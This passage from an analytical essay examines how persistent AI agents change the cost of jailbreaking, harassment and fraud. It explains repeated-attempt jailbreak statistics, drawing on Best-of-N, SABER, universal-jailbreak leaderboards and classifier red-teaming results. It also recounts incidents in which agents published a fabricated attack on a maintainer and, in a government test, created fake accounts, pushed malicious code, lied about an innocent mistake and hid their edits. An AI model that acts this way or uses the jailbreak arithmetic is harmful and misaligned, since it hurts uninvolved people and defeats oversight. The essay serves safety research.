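At $15 an hour, the 78 seconds a person spends on each task cost about 33 cents, and the most expensive models save only about a third of that. Sun and colleagues conclude that the commercial agents "offer no cost advantage for large-scale use". That comparison fits a troll farm, which pays wages, better than someone acting alone, who is limited by time and patience. A thousand of these tasks would take a person nearly 22 hours. GUI-Owl, a small open-weight model that runs on one consumer graphics card, would need about 16 hours and no breaks. Gemini would need almost 89 hours on a single phone and would cost $215.

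Refusals can affect the cost of a completed task more than token prices do. GPT-5.4 refused 38 of the 50 tasks and completed 3, at roughly $2 per completed task. The three small local models never refused.

The study provides little evidence about stamina. A researcher approved every action and blocked the final harmful step in each task, and a bulk job such as mass reporting counted as complete after two actions. The study therefore gives a good idea of what one attempt costs, but it does not show that an agent could make a thousand attempts unattended.

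Attempts at harder tasks cost more. In AISI's hacking exercises, a run capped at 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. For $1,000, someone could buy about a hundred such runs, or about 4,650 phone tasks at Gemini's price. Money still limits the number of attempts, but that limit is high for simple tasks.

### Long runs, errors and restarts

Agents can get worse over a long run even though they don't tire. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and a long task fills it. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agent failures, cites research on web agents whose success rate could fall from 40–50% on short versions of a task to below 10% when the same task came in the middle of a longer history. The agents mostly lost track of the goal and got stuck in loops. The review also reports that most agents have little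 ability to detect and undo an early mistake, which then affects everything that follows.

*OdysseyArena* (2026) examined 47 failed runs by Gemini 3 Pro. In 38 of them the agent settled too early on a poor strategy, and in 13 it kept repeating invalid actions despite being told they were invalid. In those 13 runs the agent was like the spam script, tireless but unable to adapt. Newer models probably do this less, since they use large budgets much better in AISI's tests.

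Restarting can prevent errors from building up. If each step carries a 1% chance of a mistake from which the agent never recovers, a run of 50 steps has a 61% chance of staying clean, but a run of 500 steps has less than a 1% chance. The agent would need about 150 full runs on average, or roughly 75,000 steps, to get one clean run of 500. If the job is instead split into ten stages of 50 steps, and each stage is checked and restarted only if it fails, each stage takes about 1.65 tries on average and the whole job takes roughly 830 steps. This saving depends on having a way to distinguish a good stage from a bad one.

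Restarting an agent can also fix some kinds of giving up. An engineer at Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work too soon when it seemed close to filling its context window. Clearing the window and starting a fresh agent with handover notes solved this. Claude Opus 4.5, released two months later, did not show the problem, and Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* calls the restarts "dead weight" for that model. Anyone relying on agents to give up early is therefore relying on a weakness that developers are trying to remove.

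Other stalls are harder to fix. *OptionWorld* (2026) tested agents as long-term personal assistants, and nearly half of the failures came after the assistant had obtained the main facts in time. Reminders could restart a stalled action, but the rest of the work could still miss the deadline. "Keep going" worked better on the zeta function, perhaps partly because that work had no deadline.

Some agents have the opposite problem and keep working when they should stop. In *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026), agents with a longer training horizon were better at recovering from setbacks but sometimes spoiled work that was already correct, for example while fixing a minor formatting issue. On one task, a shorter-horizon agent succeeded in 5 of 8 attempts, while a longer-horizon agent succeeded in 3 of 8 and took nearly twice as many steps.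 Eight attempts are too few to draw much from the difference, but the failed runs show how continued work can spoil a correct result. Restarting the agent doesn't fix this, because it still needs a reason to stop.

Restarts add tokens and delay, because each new agent has to read the notes left by the last one. The operator also still has to judge whether the work is any good. The Anthropic engineer found that agents confidently praised their own mediocre output. A separate checking agent helped, but only after the engineer had spent several rounds reading its logs and correcting its judgement. METR's investigators had about 1,300 very long transcripts from the Hugging Face incident, and had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

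OpenAI advises organisations to stop assuming that the limited attention of individual human attackers constrains sophisticated operations. That seems sensible for defenders, though attackers who need accurate results still have to check them, as those behind the 2025 espionage campaign did. Someone who only wants to flood a victim or a public office with messages has much less to check, because even a bad message takes up the recipient's time.

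## Repeated attempts to break an AI model's safeguards

An agent trying to get past a model's safeguards finds out within seconds when it has failed, because the model refuses or a filter blocks the answer. It can then try again at once. Suppose that every try has the same chance p of success and that the tries are independent. The chance of at least one success in N tries is then:

1 − (1 − p)^N

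If each try has the same independent chance p of getting past a safeguard, the chance that all N tries fail is (1 − p)^N. For a safeguard that stops 999 attempts in 1,000, p is 0.001, and the chance of getting through at least once is about 2% after 20 tries, 63% after 1,000 and over 99.99% after 10,000. Someone who gives up after an evening of 20 tries will probably conclude that the safeguard works. A program that makes 10,000 tries will almost certainly get through, even if its tries are no cleverer than the person's.

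According to the *International AI Safety Report*, sophisticated attackers succeed about half the time within ten attempts. If all attempts were equally likely to work, a 6.7% chance per attempt would be enough to produce that rate.

### Easy requests and hard requests

Tests usually cover many harmful requests and report the attack success rate at N, the share of requests that succeed at least once in N attempts. This rate rises more slowly than it would if every request had the same chance of success, because models refuse some requests far more reliably than others. For example, suppose a test has two requests, one with a 10% chance of success per attempt and the other with a 0.01% chance. After 100 independent attempts at each, the first has almost certainly succeeded at least once, but the second has only about a 1% chance of having done so, so the expected rate is about 50%. If both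 requests had the average chance of about 5% per attempt, the expected rate would be about 99%.

| Tries | Request with p = 0.1 | Request with p = 0.0001 | Average of the two | If both had the average p (about 0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.01% | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 65% | 0.1% | 33% | 40% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 1% | 50% | 99% |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 9.5% | 55% | nearly 100% |
| 10,000 | nearly 100% | 63% | 82% | nearly 100% |

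The safeguards fail on the easy request within the first 100 tries. After that, the average can rise only through slower gains on the hard request, so going from 100 tries to 1,000 adds only about 5 points.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found the same pattern in real data. They looked at models solving mathematics problems and at attempts to jailbreak models with 159 harmful requests. On each single problem or request, failure became exponentially less likely with more tries, as the formula predicts. But the average over all of them followed a power law:

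−log(average success rate) ≈ a × N^(−b)

When the success rate is close to 100%, the left side is roughly the share of requests that have not yet succeeded. Under a power law, each tenfold increase in tries cuts this share by the same factor, whereas under exponential decline a fixed number of extra tries would be enough for the same cut.

Schaeffer and colleagues proved that the power law appears if enough requests have a tiny chance p of success on each attempt and, under mild conditions, only if they do. Specifically, the density of requests near p = 0 must be roughly proportional to p^(b − 1). A smaller b means more of these very hard requests and a slower rise in the average success rate. One model in the data, Llama 3 8B, had no such group of requests. Every request succeeded against it within the attempt budget, and its average success rate rose faster than any power law.

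So the average is a poor guide to any particular request. A budget that breaks 80% of the test may still fail on the hardest requests, while someone who only wants insults or a scam message may need just a few tries.

### Predicting a thousand tries from a hundred

Making thousands of tries on every request is expensive, so researchers would like to predict the result from a smaller test. In January 2026, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, proposed a method called SABER. It assumes that the values of p across requests follow a Beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. For large N, this gives:

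success rate at N ≈ 1 − [Γ(α + β) ÷ Γ(β)] × N^(−α)

Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole. A small α means that many requests almost never succeed, and a large β means that few requests succeed easily. The average success rate on a single try is α ÷ (α + β).

With α = 0.4 and β = 4, for example, the single-try rate is 9%. The formula gives about 73% at 100 tries and 89% at 1,000. Each tenfold increase in tries reduces the share of unbroken requests to about 40% of what it was. A larger α makes the success rate rise faster. (Feng and colleagues remark at one point that a small α makes risk grow rapidly, but their formula implies the opposite.)

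The version that worked best in most of their tests starts from the success rate actually measured after n tries, and needs only α from the fitted curve:

success rate at N ≈ 1 − (1 − success rate at n) × (n ÷ N)^α

They tested this with three kinds of attack, two models and two automated judges of whether an answer was harmful. Using 100 tries per request, they predicted the success rate at 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. A simpler method, which puts each request's observed success rate straight into the repeated-attempt formula, was off by 12.04 points because it assumes that a request that failed 100 times will never succeed. If each try has a 0.5% chance of success, there is a 61% chance that 100 tries will all fail, but less than a 1% chance that 1,000 will.

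SABER also helps to explain why the best attack for one try may not be the best for many. For example, an attack that always works on 30% of requests and never on the rest is six times as successful on a single try as one with a 5% chance on every request. By the seventh try the second attack has caught up, and after 100 tries it has succeeded on about 99% of requests, while the first is still at 30%. Feng and colleagues saw a similar reversal on GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model. Simple random variation of the request did worse on one try than a model trained to write attacks, but had overtaken it by 15 tries. At 1,000 tries, random variation had succeeded on 93% of requests and the trained attacker on 75%. A test that allows only one try per request can therefore lead a developer to underestimate the attack that is more dangerous over many tries.

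Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes the Beta distribution and the power law that follows from it. In tests on five small open-weight models, the exponent drifted upwards as the number of tries grew, which suggests that there are fewer extremely hard requests than a Beta curve implies. If so, SABER should tend to underestimate the success of attackers who can make many tries. Feng and colleagues' results mildly support this, since nine of their twelve predictions for 1,000 tries were too low and only two were too high. Biroli instead proposes a five-parameter model, and used it to extrapolate from 100 tries to 10,000. The disagreement matters most for the hardest few percent of requests, which may well include the most dangerous ones.

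### From Best-of-N to the models of 2026

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024), by John Hughes (not the Hughes who studied the cybercrime forums), Price and colleagues, drew attention to this kind of attack. The researchers resubmitted each harmful request with small random changes until one version worked or they reached 10,000 tries. They succeeded on 89% of requests to GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models. The method needed no understanding of the model and no AI agent, because an ordinary script can make random changes all night.

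By 2026, the leading models differed widely in how well they withstood repeated attempts. In July, FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, tested four of them for universal jailbreaks, which work on many different requests (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026, *AI Security Leaderboard*). A jailbreak counted as universal if it succeeded more than 75% of the time in at least one of five areas covering weapons and cyberattacks. The researchers tried 1,000 randomly assembled candidates and 500 that experts had helped assemble.

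| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random candidates | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert-guided candidates | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

The zeros are good news for defenders, but they don't rule out a low success rate. By the repeated-attempt formula, if 0.3% of all possible random candidates worked on a model, a test of 1,000 would still find none that worked about 5% of the time, while someone trying 10,000 would almost certainly find one. The true rate may be far lower, or zero.

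Timm and colleagues also left out attacks that adjust to the model's answers, so their test measures only the effect of repetition. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) included both attacks that adjust and attacks that don't. (A red team attacks a system with permission, to find its weaknesses.) The study used 7,826 harmful requests and hundreds of thousands of automated attempts, and a panel of three AI judges checked every apparent success. Both models resisted most attacks, and fixed ways of disguising a request hardly worked. Most successes came from attacks that adjusted to the model's answers, and the strongest of these succeeded against Opus 4.8 about 11% of the time.

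This fits the distinction between a spam script and an agent. Developers of the best-defended models seem to have blocked most of what blind repetition could achieve in 2024. These models are still vulnerable to attackers who learn from each refusal, a task that used to require a patient person.

Some developers now report how well a model's safeguards hold up by the number of attempts an attacker gets. One test in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives adaptive attackers n attempts, and the model passes only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all of them. OpenAI reports that Astra did better on this test than the company's earlier models. The card also covers prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an agent will read. OpenAI reports an estimated 8.5% chance that at least one of 15 injection attempts would succeed against Astra, compared with 27.0%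 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

That is a large improvement, but a single figure of 8.5% doesn't show what would happen with more tries. If every scenario has a 0.6% chance of failing on each try, nearly all would fail within 1,000 tries. If 8.5% of scenarios fail quickly and the rest never do, further tries would achieve nothing. The truth is probably somewhere in between, and finding out where requires measuring the failure rate at many different numbers of tries.

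### Hours of human effort

Developers have often rated safeguards by how long people took to break them. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a prototype filter that withstood thousands of hours of attempts by human testers to find a universal jailbreak. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* shows a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart, although the institute has found weaknesses in every system it has tested.

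Hours were a sensible measure of a safeguard's strength while people had to supply the ideas and do most of the typing. They also roughly indicated who would be deterred. A paid tester may spend 30 hours on a problem, but a person with a passing grudge probably won't, especially with no assurance that the thirtieth hour will go better than the first. A rating in hours therefore partly reflects attackers' fatigue, which is a latent structural constraint in Surden's sense. If an agent does the work, it may still take 30 hours, but no person has to spend that time on it.

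Anthropic's later test results include both hours and attempts. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares four versions of the company's filters. Testers had eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk flaw if it got answers to more than five of them with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give, and as a universal jailbreak if it did so for all eight.

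| Version of the filters | Attempts | High-risk flaws | Flaws per 1,000 attempts | Universal jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 4, after 27 hours on average |
| Checks answers together with questions | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 1, after 100 hours |
| Two-stage screening | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | None in the main test |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | None |

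The production version has the lowest rate of flaws, but testers found only one flaw in it, which is not much to base a ranking on. If it were no better than the two-stage version, the expected number of flaws in 198,000 attempts would be 1.7, and testers would find one or none about half the time. The evidence for improvement over the previous generation looks stronger, though a result this good would occur by chance about one time in nine if there were no real improvement.

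Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production version and made about 114 attempts an hour, or one every 32 seconds. That is fast for people typing by hand, so some of them had probably automated part of the work. An agent making one attempt per second would need only 55 hours to make as many, but it wouldn't necessarily find as much, because the testers spent some of their time thinking.

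The FAR.AI figures give a rough idea of how much that thinking helps. Per candidate tried, the expert-guided search found universal jailbreaks about 12 times as often as the random search on Grok 4.5, and about 26 times as often on Gemini 3.1 Pro. An attacker without expertise could in principle make up for that by trying 12 or 26 times as many candidates, which is much easier for a program than for a person who gets tired. Timm and colleagues also found that experts and random search did best in the same areas on the same models, which suggests that the experts were exploiting known weak points more efficiently rather than discovering new ones.

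Human testing can also miss jailbreaks that people with better tools find. The main test of the two-stage filters produced no universal jailbreak in 569,000 attempts, but Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts working outside the programme did find some, with substantial effort and automated tools. In February 2026, UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* described an attack that automated the search for ways past filters that had withstood thousands of hours of human effort. The attack drew so many flags, however, that ordinary accounts would probably have faced a ban.

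The number of hours an attack takes is still informative when attackers work by hand. For automated attacks, better measures are how many attempts, how much money and how many flagged messages a success takes, because these can still limit an agent's operator. Anthropic's 2026 draft scale for rating the severity of cybersecurity jailbreaks still uses human effort. One of its four scores depends on how much effort and skill it takes to turn a known jailbreak into a working attack. This score is higher if the model does more of the work, so the scale partly accounts for automation. The score for how easily an attacker could obtain the technique is zero if finding it takes months of specialist work. That score may need to change if agents become able to do this work.

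### When tries are not independent

The repeated-attempt formula assumes that tries are independent, but tries often resemble one another. In Biroli's model, each wording of a request has its own difficulty, which stays the same on every try. Suppose that one wording in a hundred has a 10% chance of working each time and the other 99 never work. The average chance per try is then 0.1%. Someone who makes 1,000 tries, each with a new wording chosen at random, has a 63% chance of success. Someone who picks one wording at random and repeats it 1,000 times has only a 1% chance, because they most likely picked one that never works. If an AI model always gives the same answer to the same words, 1,000 identical tries have the same chance of success as one.

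Correlated tries can also favour the attacker. An agent that learns from refusals is more likely to succeed on its five-hundredth try than on its first, so the formula underestimates its chance of success. Such learning probably explains why adaptive attacks did best in the test of Fable 5 and Opus 4.8. The rate of one flaw in 198,000 attempts should also not be read as a fixed chance per attempt, because testers make many failed attempts while working towards the one that succeeds.

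### Successes that are no use

A judge may count an answer as harmful even though it wouldn't help anyone do harm. *Depth, Not Breadth* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counted 67 of 100 requests as getting past one open-weight model's defenses within 100 tries, but only 24 produced an answer with operationally useful details.

Getting past a filter can also make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues tested this on Claude Opus 4 with two attacks that worked on their earlier filters. The model normally got 74.2% of a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions right, but only 49% under one attack and 32.3% under the other. An attacker who can't tell the right answers from the wrong ones has gained little. Anthropic's draft scale gives a lower score to a jailbreak that produces many outputs of which only a few work, because the attacker then has to supply the expert judgement.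 Persistence helps little here unless the agent can test the answers, and a recipe for a weapon is much harder to test than computer code.

Many harmful projects also need several answers. If a project needs eight, and an attacker has a 63% chance of getting each one, the chance of getting all eight is only 2.5%. More tries would raise that figure quickly if the eight requests were equally hard. If one is far harder than the others, the attacker can't finish the project until that request succeeds, and the average success rate across the eight doesn't predict how long that will take.

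Judges also make mistakes, and more tries give them more chances to do so. If an automated judge wrongly marks one refusal in 1,000 as harmful, it will almost certainly record at least one success over 10,000 tries at a request that the model always refuses. In Feng and colleagues' tests, random variation against Llama-3.1-8B succeeded on 98% of requests after 1,000 tries according to one judge and 88% according to the other. Some of the rise in success rates with more tries may therefore come from judging errors. The study of Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 reduced this risk by having its panel judge every apparent success again.

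### Patches

The formula also assumes that p stays the same, but a company that notices an attack can lower it. For example, an agent that makes 1,000 tries a day with p = 0.001 has a 63% chance of success on the first day. If the company's fixes cut p to a tenth of its value every day, the agent's total chance of success rises only to 67%. If they only halve p each day, the total rises to about 86%. A company that lowers p fast enough can therefore limit the agent's total chance of success, even if the agent never stops trying.

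Companies do patch known jailbreaks. Timm and colleagues adapted published jailbreaks instead of copying them, partly because they expected providers to have blocked the exact versions in wide circulation. Forum users complained to one another when their jailbreaks stopped working within days. OpenAI says in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it retests Astra against every jailbreak from earlier rounds and runs a round-the-clock programme to deal with new ones. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Part of this improvement may come from the choice of test, because OpenAI built at least some of its fixed tests from prompts designed to beat earlier models, which puts those models at a disadvantage.

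Improving a model's safeguards in one area doesn't necessarily improve them in others. Expert-guided testing found ten universal jailbreaks for biological weapons on Grok 4.3 and none on its successor, Grok 4.5. In the other four areas, Grok 4.5 had a similar number or more.

Stricter filters also refuse more legitimate requests. Anthropic found no jailbreak of critical severity for Claude Fable 5.1, but it had set the model's cybersecurity filters to block some harmless and borderline requests as a precaution. The production version of the company's filters for weapons questions refuses 0.05% of ordinary traffic, down from 0.38% in an early version. How far a company can lower p therefore depends partly on how many wrongful refusals its customers will tolerate.

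Patching helps least when the attacker needs to succeed only once, because even a quick fix can't take back an answer the attacker has saved. A company also can't patch a copy of an open-weight model that someone has downloaded, so only the attacker's patience and computing budget limit the number of attempts.

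## Harassment that does not stop

Harassment usually does its harm through repetition. One rude message from a stranger is soon forgotten, but a message every day for a year, from accounts that reappear as fast as the target can block them, may drive someone offline, even if no single message would interest the police. Many stalking laws reflect this by punishing a course of conduct (a series of acts) rather than any one act.

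The harasser's own time used to limit such campaigns. Suppose that it takes ten minutes to make a new account and write a message from it, and that the target needs one minute to read the message, block the account and report it. A hundred messages then cost the harasser nearly 17 hours and the target less than two. If an agent does the work, the harasser spends almost no time on it, while the target still spends the same two hours. (The calculation leaves out the distress, which falls on the target in both cases.)

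A long harassment campaign involves five main tasks: researching the target, writing messages, making accounts, replying when people respond, and coming back after a block. Simple bots could already send messages, but people had to do most of the rest. Across two incidents in 2026, AI agents did the first four tasks against real people, apparently without instructions to attack anyone. There is less evidence that agents come back after a block.

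### The matplotlib case

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. Maintainers decide which outside contributions a project accepts. In February 2026, an account on GitHub, a site where developers share code, proposed a small speed improvement to matplotlib. Willison (2026) describes the proposal as clearly AI-generated. Shambaugh closed the proposal, which responded to a task labelled "Good first issue".

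The project required a human to be involved in new code contributions, and this task was meant for beginners. Shambaugh explained in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that writing up the task had taken longer than making the change would have. The point was to let a new programmer learn. The maintainers later decided the improvement was too fragile to be worth having.

The account belonged to MJ Rathbun, an agent built on OpenClaw, software that lets people run their own AI agents. The agent looked into Shambaugh's background and wrote a 1,100-word attack on him, some of it invented. It published the attack on its blog and linked to it in a reply to the closed proposal. According to 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*, the post accused Shambaugh of "gatekeeping" and of deciding that AI agents weren't welcome. Anthropic describes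 the post as an attempt to coerce Shambaugh into reversing the decision.

Using GitHub's activity data, Shambaugh found that the agent had worked at regular intervals, day and night, from a Tuesday evening to a Friday morning. It published the attack 8 hours into this 59-hour stretch. At the hourly cost of the long session Rudenko described, the 59 hours would have cost about $90.

The agent did not attack Shambaugh or anyone else during the other 51 hours. It posted an apology before the stretch ended and went on offering code to other projects. The Shambaugh case is good evidence that an agent can write and publish a personal attack, but it isn't an example of a long campaign.

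The post kept doing harm because it stayed online after the apology. About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw sided with the agent, generally where people had linked directly to its blog. The news site Ars Technica then covered the story using quotations from Shambaugh that an AI tool had made up, and had to withdraw the article.

Shambaugh spent hours that day writing a public reply, and he thinks the reply worked. He was unusually well prepared because he had already removed his personal information from data brokers and experimented with similar agents. He also knew that the author was a machine and not an obsessive person who might wish him physical harm. Someone who didn't know that might well have been frightened.

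### Who directed the attack

Many readers doubted that the agent had acted alone. 404 Media called such agents "overhyped and misrepresented", and pointed to Moltbook, a social network for agents on which much of the activity clearly came from humans. The activity data suggest that software was doing the work, but the pattern would look much the same if a person had sent the agent one short message telling it to retaliate.

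The agent's operator later came forward anonymously. In the statement that Shambaugh published, the operator called the agent a "social experiment" in contributing to scientific software. The operator had told it to schedule its own reminders to check for mentions, find projects, propose changes and respond to comments. When the agent reported a comment, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication, and said they had reacted to the criticism that followed only by telling the agent to act more professionally.

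The operator also shared the file that defined the agent's personality. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions not to back down when it was right, but also not to be an asshole. The agent could edit this file, and the operator did not know when the line about not backing down had appeared or changed. The agent's stubbornness therefore came partly from its instructions, as in the experiments that pushed agents to keep working on impossible tasks, but the agent may have changed those instructions itself.

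Shambaugh gives a 75% chance that the agent wrote the attack without instruction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human wrote it or prompted it in an ordinary chat. These are one person's estimates, and the operator had an obvious reason to play down their part. The difference between the first two possibilities matters little to the argument about fatigue, because in both the agent did the research, writing and publishing, and the operator wrote at most a sentence or two.

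Shambaugh argues that one person with a hundred agents could do this to thousands of people, which would be an advantage of numbers. Persistence is clearer in the operator's decision to leave the agent running for six days after the attack, which the operator did not explain. Shambaugh guesses that the operator was too interested in the experiment to end it. A human harasser has to make an effort to continue, whereas an agent continues until someone makes the effort to stop it.

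### Fake accounts in a government test

Five months later, an agent used fake identities to pressure the maintainer of another project during a hacking test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which describes the test in its *Incident Report*. Seven models attempted challenges on two simulated networks, in 122 runs. AISI had left internet access on and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse to measure the most the models could do. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

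In the most serious run, Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data and had failed by the permitted routes. It noticed that a machine in the test network was contacting GitHub, as Constantin reported in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (2026). It then looked for a project whose software it thought the machine downloaded. It chose one that belonged to developers who had nothing to do with the test.

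Mythos 5 got past GitHub's sign-up checks with a proxy service and Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. It submitted malicious code to the project, researched the maintainers, and created several fake identities to urge one maintainer to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. Semafor's *Anthropic OpenAI models attempt to fool humans* reports that it also claimed to have made an innocent mistake. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

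AISI attributes this partly to the agent's persistence in looking for a way through a hard task. A mistake in the instructions had also led agents in some runs to believe that no permitted solution existed. The mistake can't fully explain the behavior, because agents behaved similarly in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

One agent also left public messages explaining how to reuse the accounts it had made, and later agents found and used them. A target who persuades a website to ban one agent may therefore soon hear from another. The test can't show how long the pressure would have lasted, because AISI ended every run within an hour of its first security alert, which came three days after the unauthorised activity began.

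### What the replays found

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the attack with simulated websites and people. Agents on long tasks periodically replace their full history with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test.

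After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. But when the researchers let it resume the task, it attacked in every sample, even with all 16 additions. Adding a section that told it not to attack stopped it in 22 of 25 samples. So a target's protests that they are a real person may have little effect on such an agent, even if it would correctly describe the harm when asked.

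Järviniemi and colleagues then tested eight models on 100 other simulated hacking challenges. The table shows the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main reason that appeared in its reasoning when it did not carry out an attack.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main stated reason for not going through with it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
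| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

Practical barriers can still stop a persistent agent. In one run, Mythos 5 gave up on a route because it couldn't send email and a captcha (a puzzle meant to block bots) stopped it from opening a GitHub account. But a model that stops only because of a practical barrier would presumably continue if the barrier were lower, so the zero for GPT-5.5 is less reassuring than the zero for Opus 5.5.

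The low rates for newer Claude models suggest a large improvement, but Järviniemi and colleagues can't say how much of it would carry over to real use. Those models were much more likely than Mythos 5 to raise the possibility that researchers were testing their alignment (whether they behave as intended). Mythos 5 did so in only 2% of runs. The figure for GPT-6 Astra is also uncertain, because it stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, and so it may have behaved differently than it would with real people.

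Constantin reports that newer models also began the attack far less often in Anthropic's own replays. But in AISI's replays of the original incident, which started when the malicious code was nearly ready to submit, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 still attacked frequently, and only Opus 5.5 never did. Some newer models may therefore be better at not starting an attack than at abandoning one, and the ability to abandon an attack determines how long a harassment campaign lasts.

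### The human version

People have worn down a maintainer without AI, and much more patiently. XZ Utils is a set of compression tools included in most versions of the Linux operating system. For years, one volunteer, Lasse Collin, did nearly all the work on it. In late 2021, an account under the name Jia Tan began sending useful improvements. In spring 2022, other accounts with almost no history elsewhere complained on the project's mailing list about slow progress and urged Collin to bring in another maintainer. Collin replied that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do, and reminded them that the project was an unpaid hobby.

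Jia Tan gradually took over much of the work. In February 2024, Jia Tan released a version of the software containing a hidden way into computers that ran it. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, discovered it that March while investigating why remote logins took about half a second longer than usual. Nobody has publicly established who was behind the Jia Tan account. Many security researchers suspect that the complaining accounts belonged to the same operation.

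Collin's fatigue mattered most here. The complaints were only a handful of emails over a few months, which anyone could have written in an afternoon. Most of the effort went into earning trust, which took more than two years of competent programming. Whoever did that was not limited by tiredness, and may have had a salary and colleagues.

An agent could do that long period of useful work with much less human effort, perhaps for dozens of projects at once. Mythos 5 skipped that work and submitted malicious code from new accounts, and people noticed. An agent that tries hundreds of routes in three days is persistent, but it doesn't necessarily have the patience to win someone's trust, which may require long periods of doing nothing suspicious.

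### Stalkers who used chatbots

US criminal cases give some idea of how stalkers use chatbots. In early 2025, a Massachusetts man agreed to plead guilty to stalking a university professor for about seven years. According to prosecutors, he gave her personal details, including her home address, to chatbots on websites where users design their own characters. The chatbots then posed as her in sexual conversations and invited strangers to her home.

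The stalking had begun years before such chatbots were available, so this man did not need AI to persist. The chatbots let him keep up an impersonation with many strangers at once, while he was asleep or at work. People who did not know they were taking part also carried out some of the harassment.

A federal indictment in Pittsburgh in December 2025 accused a man of stalking and threatening more than ten women. According to the indictment, he called ChatGPT his therapist and best friend and said it had encouraged him to keep posting despite his critics. If that is true, the chatbot helped keep him from getting discouraged, although he did all the harassing himself.

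A commenter on Shambaugh's blog described deleting a social media page after a stalker targeted it with about 300 bots that had the commenter's personal information. The comment is anonymous, and the bots may have run on ordinary scripts rather than AI. Still, a target who gets tired when the harasser does not can be expected to leave, as this commenter did.

All of this evidence comes from individual cases. They show that agents can do most of the tasks in a campaign and that some stalkers have used chatbots, but not how common either is or whether harassment lasts longer when AI is involved.

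### Would harassers hand over the work?

Many harassers presumably get something out of the act itself, such as a feeling of power or of contact with the target. They may not want an agent to do it for them, just as an angler doesn't want a machine to catch the fish. If so, few people will want to use agents for harassment.

The Pittsburgh allegations fit this objection fairly well, since the man is accused of making the threats himself and using the chatbot for encouragement. The Massachusetts case fits less well, because that man carried out much of the campaign in person but was willing to leave the impersonation to software. Harassers can keep the parts they enjoy and delegate the tedious ones, such as looking up addresses or opening dozens of accounts.

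Other harassers want a result rather than the experience of harassing someone. Whoever pressed Collin by email wanted control of a piece of software. People who pester a witness to withdraw a statement or a critic to delete a review are probably also after the result, so they have little reason to do by hand what an agent would do for them.

The two incidents with agents don't fit the objection, because they may have involved no human harasser. AISI's staff didn't want anyone to bully a maintainer. If the matplotlib operator's account is true, the operator had no grudge against Shambaugh either, and kept the agent running out of curiosity about what it would do next.

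So the objection seems strongest for obsessive stalkers and weaker for people with a passing grudge or a practical aim. Someone who loses interest in a quarrel may also lose interest in checking what their agent is doing about it.

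## Persuasion and fraud kept up for weeks

Persuasion and fraud require the target to keep talking, unlike harassment, which can hurt someone who never replies. An agent that will send messages for months gains little if the target stops reading after two days. How much persistence helps depends on how long the effect of one conversation lasts and whether the next conversation adds to it.

### One conversation

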